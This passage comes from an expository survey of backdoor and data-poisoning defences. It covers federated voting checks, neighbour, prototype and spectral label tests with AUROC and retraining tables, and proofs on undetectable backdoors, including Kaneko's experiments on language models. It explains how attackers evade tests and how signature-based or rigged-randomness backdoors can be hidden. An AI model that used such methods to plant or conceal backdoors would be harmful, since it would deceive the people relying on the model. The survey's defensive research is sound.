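Andreina and colleagues tested this defense on two attacks, each by a single client that boosted its update. In the photograph task, the attack made the model label cars in front of striped walls as birds. Ten clients voted, and at least five votes were needed to reject a round. With a history of 20 rounds, the clients caught every attack and wrongly rejected 2.1% to 2.9% of clean rounds, depending on how the data were divided. A server that tested alone with a small share of the data also caught every attack, but it wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of clean rounds.

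None of the voting clients had pictures of cars with striped walls. They noticed the backdoor because planting it in one round also changed the model's mistakes on ordinary pictures. An attacker can try to prevent these side effects by checking its model on its own data before sending the update, but it can't check the model on anyone else's data. The clients and server together still caught all the attacks that made this check, while a server alone missed a third of them under two of the three ways of dividing the data.

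In the handwriting task, the attacker made the model misclassify an entire class. With a long enough history, every voting client detected the error, so the number of votes required made no difference. But with a history of only ten rounds, the method missed every attack. Clients with ordinary examples of the class can therefore detect a label flip that succeeds in one round, even when the server can't see any of the updates.

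These tests don't cover a backdoor planted slowly by clients that train normally. In the sketch experiment, three such clients lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points over 50 rounds, or about 0.006 points per round. For a client that holds 1,230 sketches, misclassifying one more sketch lowers accuracy by about 0.08 points, so the client usually couldn't distinguish a change of 0.006 points from ordinary fluctuations. Dishonest voters also limit the method. If half of the honest clients misjudge a poisoned model because their data are unusual, ten voters can tolerate at most three malicious ones. Each voter must also download about 200 megabytes of earlier models, which compression could reduce to about 20.

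### Finding false labels in the data

Unlike a federated server, a central trainer can also examine the training examples themselves.

A person will notice that a circle labelled "donut" is mislabelled, but a training set may contain millions of images, too many to check by hand. People are also much worse at spotting altered images with correct labels. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected the results of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of such images. Automatic tests usually convert each image into a list of features and compare those with the labels.

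A neighbour test asks whether similar images have the same label. It finds the $k$ images whose features are most like those of image $i$ and calculates

$$d(i)=\frac{\text{number of those neighbours with a different label}}{k}.$$

If 19 of a relabelled circle's 20 nearest neighbours carry the label "circle", its score is 0.95. A prototype test compares each image with the average of each class instead. Writing $\mu_c$ for the average features of the images labelled $c$, and $y_i$ for the image's own label, the score is

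$$p(i)=\max_c\,\langle f_i,\mu_c\rangle-\langle f_i,\mu_{y_i}\rangle .$$

It is zero when the image matches its own class best, and positive when another class matches better. False labels also distort the averages, so Dey and Islam recalculate each one after dropping the 20% of the class's images furthest from the original average.

Spectral tests look for a hidden group within a class. For the images labelled $c$, they find the direction $v$ in which the features vary most, and score each image by

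$$\langle f_i-\mu_c,\,v\rangle^2 .$$

If 75 of the images labelled "donut" contain a corner mark that the model has learned to recognise, those 75 may lie far from the rest in one direction. SPECTRE refines this idea by using statistics that a minority of poisoned images can't easily distort.

All of these tests need features, which usually come from a model trained on the suspect data. That model has learned the false labels. If it has learned that certain circles are donuts, the features of those circles will lie among those of real donuts, and their neighbours will have the same label.

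In October 2026, Dey and Islam used FLIP to relabel 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, mostly from dog to cat, and ran the same neighbour test on features from different sources. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false label gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Where the features come from | AUROC of the neighbour test |
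|---|---|
| The model trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image model that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| The same type of network as in the first row, trained on the correct labels | 0.995 |

The last row is a control, because a defender who had the correct labels would have nothing to check. It shows that features from a trained classifier are excellent for this purpose until the classifier learns the false labels. Han and colleagues write that Deep k-NN, a well-known neighbour test, offers no advantage when the attacker has changed the labels. Dey and Islam's results support this claim for features learned from the poisoned labels, but not for features independent of those labels.

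Tests that look for a hidden group show the opposite pattern. Dey and Islam also tried activation clustering, which splits each class into two groups and flags the smaller one as suspicious. Among the photographs labelled as cats, its AUROC was 0.903 on the poisoned model's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's. The poisoned model has learned to separate the attacker's images, while DINOv2 wasn't trained on the attack and so hasn't learned to group them.

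The result may not hold for every kind of image. DINOv2 was trained on a huge collection of web images and already classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Dey and Islam didn't test medical scans or satellite images, which could be less similar to its training data.

### What deletion costs and what it leaves behind

Finding suspicious examples helps only if the model trained without them is safe. Dey and Islam deleted the suspects, retrained the model from scratch and measured the attack again. Their prototype test used features from DINOv2, while SPECTRE used features from the poisoned model. The results are averages over three runs.

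| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Prototype test | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype test | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

The prototype test removed the truck backdoor and restored nearly all the lost accuracy. About a quarter of the attack survived on dogs, although part of that is ordinary confusion, since a model trained on correct labels classifies 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats. SPECTRE also stopped the truck attack, but it deleted a fifth of every class. To catch 90% of the false labels in the truck attack, it had to delete 8,555 correctly labelled images, compared with 69 for the prototype test. SPECTRE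 becomes much more efficient if the defender knows the attacker's target class, and it would then be roughly as good as the prototype test on dogs.

The test with the best detection score didn't always lead to the safest model. For the dog attack, Dey and Islam deleted the same number of images with each of several tests. Confident Learning is a standard method for finding mislabelled data.

| Test, all on DINOv2 features | AUROC | Attack success after retraining |
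|---|---|---|
| Neighbour test | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Prototype test | 0.951 | 25.7% |

Deleting the images that the prototype test ranks highest leaves by far the weakest attack, even though the test has the lowest AUROC of the three. AUROC measures how well a test ranks all 50,000 images, but a defender who deletes 2,728 images uses only the top of the ranking. A measure that gives more weight to the top ordered these three tests more accurately, but it was also unreliable, because a variant of the neighbour test scored better than the original on both measures and still left a slightly stronger attack.

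An attacker who knows the test can avoid it. When Dey and Islam let the attacker choose only flips that the prototype test would consider normal, that test found 1.4% of them, while the neighbour test found 58.5%. But the restriction made the attack much less successful. After the defender deleted 5% of the data and retrained, the restricted attacks succeeded on between 14% and 24% of attempts. Without any deletion, their success rate was only about four or five percentage points higher, far below the unrestricted attack's 94.7%.

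Dey and Islam counted the images that an attacker could relabel while at least half of each image's neighbours still had the new label. The count depends on the pair of classes. It was 265 for dogs relabelled "cat" and zero for trucks relabelled "deer". This may explain why deletion removed the truck attack and only weakened three others, though they tested just one pair with a count of zero.

Neighbour tests can also catch altered images that keep their correct labels. If the alteration moves an image's features close to another class, its label disagrees with those of its neighbours. Han and colleagues call one such test, Deep k-NN, a strong baseline against these attacks. They propose a different method, in which an expert verifies a few clean and a few poisoned images and the defender compares the rest with both groups. On CIFAR-10, their method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images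 in attacks that used no trigger, and discarded less than 2% of the data. It only works once an investigator has confirmed at least a few poisoned images.

### Backdoors that are hard to find in principle

An ordinary poisoning attack may not meet the assumptions behind two theoretical results that are often cited as proof that testing can't determine whether a model has a backdoor.

Wang and colleagues, who designed the Southwest Airlines attack, proved in 2020 that detecting backdoors is NP-hard. Their tester has the network $f$ and a function $g$ that gives the right answers, and must decide whether the two agree on every possible input. The proof translates 3-SAT problems into this question. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. For any such list, one can build a network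 $f$ that outputs a positive number for choices that satisfy every condition and zero for all others, and let $g$ always be zero. The two then differ only if the list can be satisfied, so a method that could always tell whether they differ would solve every 3-SAT problem. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can do this.

This worst-case result rules out a fast test that is right about every possible network, unless 3-SAT can be solved quickly. A fast test could still find most of the backdoors that attackers actually plant. The proof also requires the test to detect any disagreement, even an accidental error on a single input.

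Wang and colleagues also showed that a backdoor can occupy such a small part of the input space that gradient-based methods are unlikely to find it. A simple example is a network that outputs $\max(0,\ \text{average brightness}-0.75)$ when the correct output is always zero. For images of 784 random pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, the chance that the average exceeds 0.75 is less than one in $10^{42}$. Below that threshold, the output and its gradient are both zero, so a gradient-based search has no direction to follow. This assumes that the tester starts from random noise, however, and testing a single all-white image would reveal the backdoor.

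In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a stronger attacker, a company hired to train the whole model. Their example is a bank's loan classifier that approves anyone who knows how to change a few insignificant digits of the application. They prove two kinds of undetectability.

One method hides the backdoor from testers who can only ask the model questions. The company adds a mechanism that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and changes the answer if it does. To find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, a tester would have to forge a signature. The method works for any model, and further training by the customer does not necessarily remove the backdoor.

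The other applies even when testers can read every weight and see all the training data. It covers simpler models, which compute a fixed set of random features and train only what comes after them. The company runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but draws the random features from a secretly rigged distribution. Telling these features from ones drawn as prescribed would require solving problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

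The departure test allows for chance variation in training, so it can miss this second construction, which hides the backdoor in that variation. The customer can prevent this by supplying the random numbers and demanding proof that the company used them. A federated client has less opportunity to hide a backdoor this way because it receives its starting model from the server.

Goldwasser and colleagues leave open the possibility that a defender can make a backdoor harmless without finding it. They analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input before it reaches the model, which can destroy a signature hidden in small details. The defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows the noise level can make larger ones. They also write that attacks based on poisoned data "likely fail to be undetectable", because spectral tests can expose them.

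Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a proof that supports part of this view. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor only by labelling examples according to a secret rule $V$, where $V(x)=1$ if $x$ contains the trigger. Let $S$ be those labelled examples, and let $B$ be a check of whether the trained model misbehaves on an input. Then

$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x)$$

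is a program that has learned $V$ from examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule just as well. So if no fast method can learn the rule, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret key was a single position in the text, but neither did better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

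The proof excludes attackers who tamper with the weights or the random numbers, or who optimise the poisoned inputs to suit a secret key. It also assumes that the defender has examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. Kaneko suggests that these could come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after an attack. A tester who has just received a model and has never seen it misbehave must first find such examples.
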